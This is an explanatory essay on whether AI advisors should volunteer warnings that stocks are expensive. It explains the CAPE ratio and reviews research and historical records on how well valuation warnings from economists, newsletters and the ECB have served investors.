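# Should AI Advisors Voice Contrarian Warnings Where Human Experts Forecast Poorly?

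## What a market warning says and who gives it

A stock market warning is a statement that shares cost too much or that their price has become more likely to fall. Newsletter writers, fund managers, personal financial advisors and central banks have issued such warnings for generations, and the warnings have a weak record as guides to action. Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now answer many of the same questions from the same people. The term *AI advisor* covers any such assistant that people consult on a decision, whether or not its maker sells it as an advice product. Its developers must decide when it should offer a warning that nobody asked for.

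A client has decided to put their $10,000 in savings into a stock index fund and asks an AI advisor only which fund is cheapest. A stock index tracks the price of a list of shares; the best known, the S&P 500, follows about 500 of the largest companies in the United States. An index fund buys the shares on the list and earns what the index earns, minus a fee. The advisor can look up the fees: a fund charging 0.03% costs $3 a year on $10,000, and one charging 0.5% costs $50. But the American stock market is also near its highest level since 1999 on one widely watched measure. Should the advisor mention this?

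A knowledgeable friend would probably give a market warning. But the client did not ask for one, may already know what it would tell them, and may take it as a reason to leave the money in the bank for years. Whether the warning helps depends a good deal on exactly what the advisor says.

### How expensive the market is

The measure is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, popularized by the economist Robert Shiller. An ordinary price-earnings ratio divides the price of an index by the profits its companies earned over the past year. A single year's profits are a poor guide because they fall in recessions and rise in booms. CAPE therefore divides the price by average profits over the past ten years, with both adjusted for inflation.

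Suppose an index stands at 4,030. Over the last ten years its companies earned, per unit of the index and in today's dollars, 70, 80, 85, 60, 95, 105, 110, 120, 135 and 140. (The first figure might have been $50 at the time, adjusted for a 40% rise in consumer prices since.) These earnings average 100, so CAPE is 4,030 ÷ 100, or 40.3. The ordinary ratio uses only the latest year's profits, so it is 4,030 ÷ 140, or about 29. When profits have grown quickly, a market looks much more expensive on CAPE than on the ordinary ratio.

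The real CAPE ratio for the S&P 500 was also 40.3 in the September 2026 data discussed in *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026), written for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. The ratio had not been so high since late 1999, when it reached 44.2. It was about 24% above its ten-year moving average of 32.6. Advisor Perspectives, a website for financial professionals, put the June 2026 reading of 39.5 at 123% above the historic average, in a series that went as low as 4.8 in December 1920. An advisor could use the long-run comparison to frighten a client or the ten-year comparison to reassure them, and would be quoting accurate numbers either way.

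The client's gain from owning stocks also has to be measured against something, usually cash, meaning a savings account or very short-term government debt. The excess return is the return on stocks minus the return on cash. Vanguard's *Market perspectives* (2026), an outlook from one of the largest managers of index funds, forecasts that the main US short-term interest rate will be around 4.4% at the end of 2027. If cash paid 4.4% and stocks returned 5.8%, the client's whole reward for accepting the ups and downs of stocks would be an excess return of 1.4 percentage points.

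A client with a buy-and-hold plan buys the fund and keeps it through rises and falls. A client who times the market moves between stocks and cash based on where they expect prices to go next. Market timing takes two decisions, because a client who sells, or stays in cash, must later decide when to buy.

### Three different warnings

An advisor who tells the client that stocks are expensive could mean any of the following.

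| Kind of warning | What the advisor might tell the client | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk statement: what could happen and how often it has happened, with no claim about when | "US stocks have lost about half their value twice since 2000, and they could do so again." | The history is wrong, or a repeat is impossible |
| Long-run return estimate: average returns over ten years or more, given today's prices | "At today's prices, US stocks will probably return 5% to 7% a year over the next ten years." | The ten-year average lands well outside the range |
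| Timing call: advice to buy or sell now because prices will move within some period | "Keep the money in cash, because stocks will fall by 20% within a year." | The year passes without such a fall |

Any one of these three sentences about the same market can be right while the others are wrong. Suppose stocks return a steady 10% a year for a decade. The risk statement was still true, because the two halvings happened and nothing ruled out a third, but the estimate was too low and the timing call was wrong. Now suppose stocks fall 20% in the first year and then gain 13% a year for nine years. The timing call was right, but the average return over the decade was about 9% a year, well above the estimate. Or suppose stocks gain a steady 5.8% a year. Then the estimate was right, but the fall that the client stayed in cash to avoid never came.

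Future prices cannot make the risk statement false in the same way, but it is false if it misstates the past. An advisor who told the client that US stocks halve every five years would be wrong in all of these futures, including the two in which the timing call or the estimate proved correct.

The long-run estimate is the easiest to misuse. At 5.8% a year, $10,000 grows to about $17,600 in ten years. It reaches about the same amount if stocks lose half their value in the first year and then gain 15% a year for nine years. Someone trying to time the market would want to buy now in the first case and wait a year in the second. So an advisor can be right about the decade and still have no grounds for telling the client to wait. But a client who hears "the highest since 1999" may well take it as advice to wait, whatever the advisor meant.

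Professional documents mostly keep the three separate. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, is a long risk statement. It lists weak points in government debt, the valuations of risky assets, private credit and the "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" financing of AI investment, and concludes that several of these are now more likely to give way at the same time. Its summary gives no date or probability for that event. A calm 2027 would therefore not show that the Bank was wrong, so the statement is safe for the Bank to issue but hard for the client to act on.

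Vanguard's *Setting realistic expectations* (2026) is a good example of a long-run return estimate with numbers. Using simulations as of the end of September, Vanguard expected US stocks to return between 4.8% and 6.8% a year over ten years, before inflation, taxes and costs. Three months earlier, the range was 4.2% to 6.2%. Vanguard cautions against using such forecasts as short-term outlooks. The range for US bonds, 5.1% to 6.1%, may be more useful to the client because it falls within the range for stocks. A client who assumes that stocks will comfortably beat bonds would learn more from that comparison than from a CAPE of 40.3.

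Using a model that includes CAPE, Leger forecasts a much lower return for the S&P 500 of 1.3% a year over the next 16 years, again before inflation. At that rate, $10,000 becomes about $12,300. The two forecasts cover different horizons and slightly different lists of companies, but most of the gap probably comes from the models. Leger does not try to time the market. In the same article, Leger acknowledges that valuations have limited power to predict returns over the next one to five years, and suggests looking at smaller companies and foreign markets, where prices are lower.

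Vanguard's advice is similar. It recommends staying invested while spreading money across cheaper US shares, developed foreign markets and high-quality government bonds, with the aim of building portfolios that "don't depend on getting that timing right." Vanguard does hold short-term views, including that the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates in December 2026, but it does not ask clients to bet their savings on them. For the client with $10,000, this kind of advice helps decide which fund to buy, which is at least close to what the client asked, while a timing call would reopen the question of whether to buy a fund at all.

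### Contrary to what?

An opinion is contrarian only in relation to a stated reference point. For a market warning, that point may be the market price, the experts' consensus or the client's own view.

Vanguard's estimate of 4.8% to 6.8% is contrarian for a client who expects 10% a year after a decade of high returns. Leger's 1.3% is contrarian relative to Vanguard. Neither estimate has to contradict the market price, since investors may know that they are paying a lot and accept a low return. The timing call does contradict it, because if most investors believed that stocks would fall 20% within a year, they would sell today and the price would already be lower. An advisor who predicts the fall is therefore claiming to have noticed something that people trading with their own money have missed or misjudged, which is a much larger claim and needs a better track record to support it.

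Any such record starts from a base rate, which is how often an event happens in general, before anyone considers evidence specific to the present case. If a commuter's train runs late one day in ten, the base rate of lateness is 10%, and a forecast of snow is a reason to raise that estimate. For the client, the base rate would be how often stocks have fallen by 20% within a year, counting all years regardless of CAPE.

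A warning is a false alarm if the event it predicts doesn't happen within the period it covers. If a forecaster warns of a crash without giving a date, the warning can never count as a false alarm, because the crash could still come.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in five of the days given a 20% chance of rain. A single dry day or market crash can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so checking an advisor's calibration takes many forecasts with numerical probabilities.

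Volunteering means offering a judgment that the client did not ask for. A mechanic who is asked to change a tyre and mentions that the brake pads are nearly gone is volunteering. Few drivers mind this, but they might mind more if the mechanic volunteered a view on where used-car prices were heading and whether to sell this month.

### Who gives the warnings, and who now asks an AI

People who issue market warnings have different incentives. Newsletter writers depend on subscribers who pay every month and want to hear what to do that month, so the writers have a reason to predict when to buy or sell. Fund managers usually earn a percentage of the money they manage, so they do better when clients stay invested. Dimensional, a fund manager, advises investors to tune out bearish predictions that rest on CAPE alone. That advice may be sound, but it also suits the firm. A central bank sells nothing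 to savers and is concerned with whether the financial system would survive a market fall. An unnecessary warning probably does it less harm than silence before a crisis.

A personal advisor can ask about the client's debts, job and plans, and may also owe the client a legal duty. Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, quotes the financial planner Bobbi Rebell as saying "There's no AI that is a fiduciary." A fiduciary is legally required to put the client's interests first. Rebell also says that an AI does not ask the client all the questions a planner would. In the same article, the economist Taha Choukhmane recommends AI for explaining terms, such as the difference between a mutual fund and an index fund. Answering the question about the cheapest fund is roughly similar to that use, but a remark about CAPE goes beyond explaining terms.

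Estimates of how many investors consult an AI advisor depend on who is asked and what the question is. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, written for the polling firm Gallup, reports that 18% of US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year used AI tools. People could name several sources, and 32% went to a professional advisor while 73% did their own research online. Gallup surveyed 5,075 adults in March and April 2026. About three-quarters of them had sought any guidance, so the 18% amounts to roughly one adult in seven, somewhat fewer than the "20% of Americans" in the headline of Morga's article.

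Polls of investors in Britain give much higher numbers. In Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a survey of 836 British investors in June 2026, 54% had used AI at least once for information about investing. That is a low bar, and no single use, such as comparing products or checking a decision, drew more than 14%. Use also varies with age. In *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it, four in five of the less experienced respondents used AI. Of the whole group, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is a regulated product. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's rules, though a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably come under them.

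Many more Americans use AI than trust its expertise with money. Only 3% of adults told Gallup that they had a great deal of confidence in that expertise, but some rely on it anyway. In June 2026, the pollster YouGov surveyed 854 American investors who had no current financial advisor. It found that 14% were using AI to learn about investments, and 10% (16% among the youngest adults) gave the help they could get from AI as one reason for managing without an advisor. If the client with the $10,000 is one of these people, no human advisor will bring up the price of the market later.

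## How well stock valuations forecast returns

Most of the case for taking a high CAPE seriously comes from the economists John Campbell of Harvard and Robert Shiller of Yale. In December 1996 they told the Federal Reserve Board that American stocks had a poor long-run outlook. Prices kept rising, and a few years later Campbell and Shiller repeated their case with newer data and more conviction.

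### Either prices fall or profits catch up

Campbell and Shiller's *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (2001) begins with the dividend-price ratio, the past year's dividends divided by the share price. Suppose a share costs $100 and pays $2 a year, a ratio of 2%, and suppose the ratio has always returned to about 4%. If it does so again, the dividend must rise to $4, the price must fall to $50, or each must move part of the way. So as long as the ratio stays within its historical range, an extreme ratio must forecast a change in dividends, prices, or both.

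The random-walk theory of stock prices holds that nobody can predict price changes. If that is right, high prices relative to dividends must mean that investors correctly expect dividends to grow quickly. Campbell and Shiller tested this on American data going back to 1872. The ratio of dividends to prices averaged 4.65% and crossed that average 29 times, at intervals of one to twenty years. For each starting year, they measured how much dividends and prices changed before the next crossing. The starting ratio explained 0.25% of the variation in dividend growth and 63% of the variation in price changes, so the ratio returned to its average mostly through changes in prices.

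An investor can't use the 63% directly, because nobody knows at the start whether the wait will be one year or twenty. Campbell and Shiller therefore ran the test again over fixed periods, using a regression of roughly this form:

log(real price in ten years ÷ real price today) = a + b × log(dividend-price ratio today) + error

The numbers a and b are the values that minimize the squared errors. The ratio explained less than 1% of the variation in price changes over one year and 9% over ten years. CAPE explained 30% of the variation in ten-year price growth and 40% of the variation in ten-year returns, which include dividends. It explained only 5% of the variation in the ten-year growth of average earnings, so high prices had not been a sign that profits were about to grow quickly.

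### What an R-squared of 40% is worth

These percentages are values of R-squared, which compares a model's errors with the errors of a much lazier forecast, the plain average:

R-squared = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the regression line ÷ sum of squared errors around the average)

An R-squared of 0% means the line does no better than the average, and 100% means it fits every point. In between, the typical error shrinks by less than the R-squared suggests, because R-squared is based on squared errors. With an R-squared of 40%, the typical error is 77% (the square root of 0.6) of what it would be if we predicted the average every time. With 30% it is 84%, and with 1% it is 99.5%.

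A valuation signal that is nearly useless over one year can be respectable over ten because its effect adds up faster than market noise. Suppose high valuations typically pull prices down by 2 percentage points a year, while ordinary noise moves them by 18. After one year, R-squared is about 1%. If the effect persists for ten years, it adds up to 20 points, while the noise partly cancels out and grows only to about 57. R-squared then rises to about 11%, even though the forecast for any single year is no more accurate.

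The ten-year figures also rest on less evidence than the charts appear to show. A chart of every ten-year period since the 1880s has more than a hundred points, but the decades starting in 1950 and 1951, for example, share nine years. Only about eleven of the decades don't overlap. One long boom, such as that of the 1990s, can therefore shift many points. Campbell and Shiller acknowledge this and also warn that regressions on slow-moving ratios can give biased results in small samples.

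Evidence from other countries is mixed. The data for eleven other countries began only around 1970, so the tests used four-year periods. Results for Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom resembled those for the United States. In France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland, a high dividend-price ratio preceded weak dividend growth and had little relation to later prices, as the random-walk theory predicts. The American pattern may be partly an accident of which country had long records.

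### The forecast of 1996

Two days after the December 1996 testimony, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan gave the speech that made the phrase "irrational exuberance" famous, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. A later column in Project Syndicate said the forecast behind the testimony was that the S&P 500 would lose value after inflation over the next decade, leaving a real return of about zero with dividends included.

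The columnist concluded that Shiller was wrong. In the decade to January 2006, investors earned about 6% a year after inflation and nearly doubled their money. The columnist, who had found the forecast convincing at the time, attributed the gap about equally to three causes that were not obvious in 1996: faster productivity growth, a shift of income from wages to profits, and investors' greater tolerance for risk. Greater risk tolerance had raised price-earnings ratios by around 20%, or about 1.8% a year over a decade.

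That decade started eleven months before the testimony, so this calculation starts in December 1996, the month of the testimony. In Shiller's monthly data, as reproduced by DataHub, the index averaged 743 in December 1996 and 1,416 in December 2006, while consumer prices rose by 27%. The index therefore rose 50% after inflation, or 4.1% a year, and dividends bring the real return to nearly 6% a year. A client who invested $10,000 would have had almost $18,000 in 1996 dollars at the end of the decade, whereas the forecast implied $10,000.

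Other end dates give very different answers:

| From December 1996 to | Change in the real price of the index |
|---|---|
| August 2000 | +83% |
| October 2002 | +1% |
| December 2006 | +50% |
| March 2009 | −24% |
| June 2023 | +204% |

The warning was a ten-year forecast, and over ten years it failed. It would have seemed about right in October 2002 and might have seemed prophetic in March 2009, when an investor who had bought in December 1996 had roughly broken even after counting dividends. But judging it in 2009 gives the forecast two extra years and ends the period at the bottom of the worst crash since the 1930s.

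A correct long-run worry would also have done little to help someone waiting in cash. In October 2002 they could have bought stocks at the same real price as in 1996, but CAPE was still around 22, well above its average of 16. Someone waiting for normal prices would have kept waiting, and stocks did not become a bargain until more than twelve years after the warning.

### The forecast of 2000

By January 2000 the dividend-price ratio had fallen to 1.2%, its lowest on record, and CAPE stood at 44.9 on Campbell and Shiller's figures, well above its previous high of 28.0 in 1929. Their ten-year regression on the dividend-price ratio implied that the log of the real price would fall by 0.6. They translate this as a 55% loss, which looks like a mistake, because a fall of 0.6 in the natural logarithm leaves 55% of the value, a loss of 45%.

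Campbell and Shiller's forecast was remarkably good for a ten-year forecast of the stock market. The index averaged 1,124 in January 2010, down from 1,426 ten years earlier. Consumer prices rose by 28% over the decade, so the real price fell by 39%. Campbell and Shiller adjust for inflation with producer prices, which rose faster, so by their measure the result was even closer to the forecast.

But it was one of several forecasts in the same paper. The regression on CAPE implied a fall so large that Campbell and Shiller did not believe it, because they thought a straight line could not be trusted so far outside the data used to fit it. The regression based on crossings implied that stocks would lose more than three-quarters of their real value by the time the dividend-price ratio returned to 4.65%. The ratio has still not returned to that level, and even in March 2009 it reached only about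 3.6%.

A later warning fared worse. In 2012 CAPE was 21.4, about 30% above its long-run average, and CFA Institute reported that Cliff Asness, a founder of the investment firm AQR Capital Management, thought another decade of poor returns was quite possible. Instead, the real price of the index more than doubled between November 2012 and November 2022.

### Why a good fit can fail in real time

The argument depends on the ratio returning to normal, and an investor doesn't know what normal is. Econbrowser's *Long-term perspective on the stock market*, a post on an economics blog, plots CAPE against the return over the following decade and finds it "pretty clear in hindsight" that expensive years were terrible times to buy. A line on the chart marks the average CAPE at 16, but that average includes data from the years after each purchase, which the buyer could not have seen.

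The normal level may also change. People in the 1990s offered many reasons why it had, and Campbell and Shiller estimated the effects of some. Companies had begun buying back their own shares instead of paying dividends, which lowers the dividend-price ratio without making shares more expensive. Studies of the largest firms suggested adding 0.75 to 1.39 percentage points to the ratio in the late 1990s to correct for this, which raised it only to the bottom of its old range. Another study argued that accountants treat spending on software, brands and organization as a cost when it is an investment, and that true profits were 27% higher. If profits had been understated by that much throughout the preceding decade, a CAPE of 44.9 would fall to about 35, still far above the 1929 record.

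These were fair replies in 2001, and the crash of the following years seemed to confirm them. Since then CAPE has been below 16 for only a few months, in 2008 and 2009. Siegel's *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2016) attributes part of this to accounting. Newer rules make companies write down assets when their market value falls, which lowers reported earnings and raises CAPE. The model forecasts better, and predicts higher returns, when it uses a more consistent measure of profits from the national accounts. This correction may well be right, but it was made after the forecasts had come out too low, and an investor in 1996 could not have known which correction to make.

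Even an investor who correctly judges the normal level of valuations can't tell from that when valuations will return to it. They crossed that level in 1955 and not again until 1975, a wait longer than most people would tolerate and a good part of a working life.

### Forecasts tested without hindsight

An out-of-sample test makes each forecast using only the data an investor would have had at the time. To forecast the return for 1950, the researcher estimates the regression on data up to 1949, then repeats this for each later period. R-squared in this test compares the model's errors with those of someone who always forecast the average return up to that date. It can be negative, which means the investor would have done better to use the average instead.

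In 2008, Welch and Goyal applied this test to the best-known signals in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*. Most of the signals did badly, and the models would not have helped an investor time the market using the information available at the time. The equity premium in the title is another name for the excess return.

In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 newer variables from 26 papers, along with the 17 from Goyal and Welch's earlier study, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer predicted the equity premium even with hindsight. Half of the rest did poorly out of sample, though a few held up reasonably well.

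The traditional valuation ratios were not among the few variables that forecast returns well. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, a summary of results with data to 2020, reports out-of-sample R-squareds for monthly returns of −0.12% for the dividend-price ratio and −1.24% for the earnings-price ratio. The earnings-price ratio's coefficient fell from 0.97 in the first half of the sample to 0.04 in the second, so the relationship had almost vanished. These results are for the ordinary earnings-price ratio, and CAPE might have done better.

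In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) argue that valuations can forecast returns out of sample. Responding to an earlier version of Welch and Goyal's work, they reason that a sensible investor would disregard implausible regression results. In the early 1930s, for example, the short data then available implied that cheap stocks would do badly, and the raw model forecast a negative equity premium. Campbell and Thompson override the regression when its coefficient has the wrong sign, and they replace any negative forecast of the premium with zero. With these rules, the inverse of CAPE has an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.43% for monthly returns.

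Campbell and Thompson show that even an R-squared of 0.43% can be useful to investors. It should be compared with the square of the Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation (a measure of how much returns vary). Since 1871 the monthly Sharpe ratio for American stocks has been 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. An investor who ignores the signal and keeps a sensible fixed share of their money in stocks earns an average excess return proportional to that 1.2%. One who adjusts the share each month according to the signal earns a return roughly proportional to 1.2% plus 0.43%, a gain of 0.43 ÷ 1.2, or 36%. For an investor with moderate aversion to risk, the gain is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

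The argument is good, and it rules out dismissing CAPE just because its R-squared is small. Campbell and Thompson add that a large one would be "too profitable to believe." But their investor isn't much like the client with $10,000. Part of the higher return is compensation for taking more risk, and the calculation leaves out trading costs. In their risk-adjusted calculation, the investor can borrow to hold stocks worth up to 150% of the portfolio. The signals also performed worst relative to the historical average in the most recent period they studied, from 1980 to 2005. Thompson worked at Arrowstreet Capital, an investment firm that Campbell had helped to found, so neither was disinterested in whether skilled forecasting is profitable, though that is no reason to doubt the algebra.

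### Trading on CAPE

A timing strategy turns the forecast into a rule. The simplest version holds only stocks when CAPE is below its normal level and only cash when it is above. Pfau (2011), in *Long-Term Investors and Valuation-Based Asset Allocation*, simulates this rule on Shiller's data from 1871 to the start of 2010, checking CAPE once a year. The result depends heavily on where normal comes from:

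| Strategy | Could an investor have followed it at the time? | Value in 2010 of $1 invested in 1871 |
|---|---|---|
| Sell when CAPE is above its average for 1881–2010 | No | $183,618 |
| Sell when CAPE is above its median for 1881–2010 | No | $124,147 |
| Sell when CAPE is above its average to date | Yes | $97,023 |
| Sell when CAPE is above its median to date | Yes | $94,866 |
| Always hold stocks | Yes | $95,404 |
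| Always hold half stocks, half cash | Yes | $13,426 |

The rule easily beats the market when it uses hindsight, but only ties it otherwise. In the hindsight versions, swapping the median for the average is worth almost $60,000, even though nobody could have had strong views in advance about which to use.

Pfau thinks that tying with a stocks-only portfolio is better than it looks, and this view has some merit for cautious investors. The version of the timing strategy that used the median to date was out of stocks nearly half the time, yet it earned the same 8.6% a year as holding stocks throughout. Its worst fall was 24%, compared with 61% for holding stocks. Few cautious people hold only stocks. The timing strategy ended up with about seven times as much money as a portfolio split evenly between stocks and cash, which carried broadly similar risk.

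He also tests a milder rule, adapted from the investors Benjamin Graham and David Dodd, who wrote a textbook in the 1930s. The saver normally keeps half the portfolio in stocks, cutting that to 25% only when CAPE is more than a third above its usual level and raising it to 75% only when CAPE is more than a third below. In 99 of 110 overlapping thirty-year careers, this saver did at least about as well as one who always kept half in stocks. The other 11 careers all ended between 1997 and 2007. This is the best evidence for acting on valuations, and it supports adjusting the share in stocks partially rather than moving entirely into cash.

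Pfau acknowledges most of the weaknesses in his analysis. The simulations leave out taxes and trading costs, and at 1% each, the all-or-nothing rule's 27 switches would have cut the final sum by roughly a quarter. Index funds did not exist until the 1970s. The 110 careers overlap heavily, and the record contains only four separate thirty-year periods. The strategy would also be hard to stick to. An investor following the all-or-nothing rule would have moved to cash at the start of 1989 and missed the entire boom of the 1990s.

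Pfau's end date also favors market timing, because his data stop in January 2010, soon after a crash. He rightly criticizes an earlier study by Kenneth Fisher, who founded an investment firm, and Meir Statman for stopping in 2002, soon after a huge boom had made buying and holding look better. CAPE was above its median in January 2010 and has never returned to it. An investor who kept following the all-or-nothing rule would have moved into cash and stayed there while the real price of the index rose by about 175% by June 2023.

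Some investment professionals have come to a similar view. Asness, Ilmanen and Maloney (2017), in *Market Timing*, contrast the encouraging long-run evidence with results in practice that were "directionally right but weak and disappointing." All three worked at AQR, whose funds rely heavily on buying cheap assets and following price trends, so the admission goes against their commercial interest. They think timing improves when an investor combines valuations with price trends. AQR's *Sin a Little* (2015), a shorter piece on the same research, still finds timing one or two markets very hard and advises investors to do it a little, "perhaps very little."

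### What a client could use

The evidence supports giving the client a lower estimate of long-run returns. Suppose real returns over ten-year periods have averaged 6.5% a year, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that today's CAPE lowers the estimate to 2%. In ten years, $10,000 grows to about $18,800 at 6.5% and about $12,200 at 2%. Someone saving for retirement should know about that difference, since they may need to save more or retire later.

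The range around the estimate is still wide. If CAPE explains 40% of the variation in returns, the standard deviation of the forecast error falls from 5 percentage points to 3.9. The client would have about a two in three chance of earning between −2% and 6% a year. The top of that range is about what investors earned in the decade after the 1996 testimony. The true range is probably wider, because the 40% comes from a model fitted with hindsight.

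An advisor who tells the client to keep the $10,000 in the bank until prices fall is relying on valuations to predict the next year or so, but they explain less than 1% of the variation in prices over that period. If stock returns typically vary by 18 percentage points from year to year, knowing the valuation ratio reduces that uncertainty only to about 17.9 points.

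## Whether clients gained from advisors' warnings

Simulations show what following a mechanical rule would have earned. A human advisor might do better by adding judgment, or worse by losing their nerve, so we need separate evidence on whether advisors' actual warnings helped clients.

### What a fair test needs

You can always find someone who predicted the last crash, so a fair test of advisors' warnings has to start with dated advice written down before the outcome. It also has to include the advisors who quit. If 100 newsletter writers guess at random and the 60 with the worst results quit, the remaining 40 will look skilled.

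Clients' returns should be compared with a benchmark that carries the same risk as the advice. An advisor who keeps half of clients' money in cash will lag a rising market but lose less in a crash, so the right comparison is with a client who always holds half in cash. Trading costs, fees and taxes reduce what the client keeps. Since clients may ignore advice or follow it months late, the best evidence comes from their own accounts.

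No body of evidence meets all of these conditions:

| Evidence | Dated advice? | Includes those who quit? | Equal-risk benchmark? | Costs and taxes? | Shows what clients did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletters, 1980–1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trading costs only | No |
| Central banks' warnings | Yes | Only two banks | No | No | No |
| Tactical funds | Trades, not advice | In some tests | Roughly | Fund fees, not taxes | Rarely |
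| Advisors' client accounts | No | Yes | Yes | Fees, not taxes | Yes |

Most of this research also covers all kinds of timing advice. A newsletter may tell its readers to sell because stocks are expensive, or because of interest rates or the shape of a chart. The results are therefore more like a base rate for valuation warnings than a direct test of them.

### Newsletters that told readers when to sell

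The most careful study, *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1994), covers 237 newsletter strategies from June 1980 to December 1992. Each strategy was a series of recommended splits between stocks and cash, so a cut in stocks from 80% to 20% was in effect a warning. A firm that tracked newsletters logged each recommendation on the day it arrived in the mail and kept the records of newsletters that later closed. Only 13 of the 237 strategies ran for the whole period.

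A portfolio that followed all the newsletters equally returned 10.9% a year after trading costs, while the S&P 500 returned 15.8%. But the newsletters kept much of their readers' money in cash, and their combined returns varied only about half as much as the market's. For a fairer comparison, Graham and Harvey matched each newsletter with a fixed mix of stocks and cash whose returns varied by the same amount. The mix for the combined portfolio was about 53% stocks and 47% Treasury bills (short-term government debt), and it still outperformed the portfolio by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

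Of the 237 strategies, 200 lagged their fixed mix. These results leave out taxes and the price of the newsletter. A $200 subscription would have cost a client with $10,000 another 2% a year.

Graham and Harvey also checked whether the newsletters changed their advice at the right times. Only 42% of them tended to cut their recommended share in stocks before months in which the market fell, about what would be expected by chance. This is the closest the study comes to scoring warnings.

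Some newsletters did very well or very badly. The Granville Market Letter was once among the best known, but its trading portfolio lost 5.4% a year during one of the great bull markets. One strategy from Bob Nurock's newsletter gained 22.5% a year, but Nurock had seven entries in the database, and another lost 11.8% a year. A reader who had correctly judged Nurock to be talented would still have needed to pick the right strategy.

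One year's results gave readers little help in picking the next year's winners. A newsletter that beat the market on a risk-adjusted basis one year had a 37% chance of doing so again the next, compared with 32% for one that fell short. Longer records were more informative, but mainly about which newsletters to avoid. Of 46 newsletters with results in two consecutive four-year periods, only three beat the market in both.

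*Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (Graham and Harvey, 1997) examined 326 newsletter strategies from 1983 to 1995. It again found that newsletters as a group had no special information about where the market was going, though one on a hot streak might be worth following. Harvey said in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsletter Writers* that by one measure only 16.5% of the newsletters had given valuable advice, and that a steady mix of 70% stocks and 30% Treasury bills had beaten most of them.

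The newsletters were useful in one way, because the market tended to become more turbulent when their recommendations on how much to hold in stocks differed more than usual. A one-standard-deviation increase in this disagreement raised trading volume by 15% in the first month and volatility by about 11% over three months. An advisor who reads widely and finds the experts unusually divided therefore has some grounds for telling a client to expect larger price swings, but none for saying which way prices will go.

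### A subgroup with apparent skill

*Behavior and Performance of Investment Newsletters Analysts* (Pons-Sanz and Kumar, 2002), which examined 353 newsletters from June 1980 to November 2001, provides the best evidence in favor of newsletters. As a whole, they did not beat a passive strategy, but two subgroups showed some ability to time the market. One changed its advice often, and the other was contrarian. Contrarian newsletters here are those that trade against the market's recent direction, buying after prices fall and selling after they rise, which doesn't require a view on CAPE.

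Pons-Sanz and Kumar also found that a client could have beaten the market by 2.56% a year, after adjusting for risk, by following the newsletters with the best results over the previous ten months. The newsletter tracker Mark Hulbert, whose database they used, was impressed. He wrote in *Surprising news about market timing* that 20% to 40% of the newsletters beat buying and holding, depending on which of half a dozen risk formulas the researchers chose, and that this was more than chance would produce. But before costs, about half of a group of random guessers should beat a benchmark of equal risk, so the comparison with chance probably rests on a stricter test than simply coming out ahead.

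The subgroup results are harder to judge. There are many ways to sort 353 newsletters, and if a researcher uses the usual 5% threshold to test ten groups that have no skill, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear skilled. The ten-month window has the same problem, because Hulbert describes it as the period over which the effect was strongest. To follow the strategy, a client would also have had to track every newsletter and be ready to adjust their holdings daily.

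The contrarian result is also hard to use in defense of warnings because it doesn't separate the gains from buying after a crash from the gains from selling after a rise. The result covers 1980 to 2001, and the American market recovered from every large fall in that period up to 2000, so a newsletter could have earned its good record mostly by telling readers to buy after a crash. Advice to sell after a rise, which is the part that resembles a valuation warning, might have added nothing.

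Brown, Cao-Alvira and Powers (2013), in *Do Investment Newsletters Move Markets?*, cite this study among others but summarize the literature as showing no ability to beat an appropriate benchmark. They also found that subscribers traded aggressively on newsletters' stock picks, though the advice was worth nothing on average. The contrarian result might still be real, but a test on newsletters published after 2001 would be much more convincing than reanalyzing the same two decades.

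### Twelve years of warnings from the ECB

Central banks have no subscribers to please, so their warnings might do better. *The ECB has been warning about expensive stocks since 2014*, an August 2026 column in The Irish Times, describes the record of the European Central Bank (ECB).

In November 2014 the ECB warned that CAPE for the S&P 500 was 60% above its long-run average. It had been higher only in 1929, 1999 and 2007, each time before prices collapsed. In 2016 the ECB noted that such valuations had been "harbingers of impending large corrections." It warned again in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. In November 2022, a few weeks after the market hit a major low, the ECB still thought valuations looked stretched, and it has warned every year since.

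With dividends included, the S&P 500 has risen 360% since the first of these warnings. A client who ignored the ECB's warning and invested $10,000 in November 2014 would have had about $46,000 by August 2026, a gain of almost 14% a year. If stocks had then lost half their value, the client would still have had $23,000. A 78% fall would have brought the client back to $10,000, and a slightly smaller fall would have left them even with someone who had earned interest on cash.

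The 2021 warning looks good by itself, since the market fell by about a fifth in 2022. But in November 2022, when a client who had sold should have been buying back, the ECB was still saying that stocks were expensive. The original argument from history was also weaker than it sounded, because three earlier peaks are a very small sample and the fourth case turned out differently.

The usual reply, that the ECB was never advising savers, is largely right. According to the Irish Times column, regulators exist to highlight what could go wrong, while investors have to decide whether the risk justifies selling. A bank supervisor who reads the 2014 warning can ask whether banks and insurers would survive a crash, which is worth asking in any year and doesn't require giving up a 360% gain. The fair test of these warnings is how well the financial system held up when prices did fall, which the S&P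 500's return doesn't measure.

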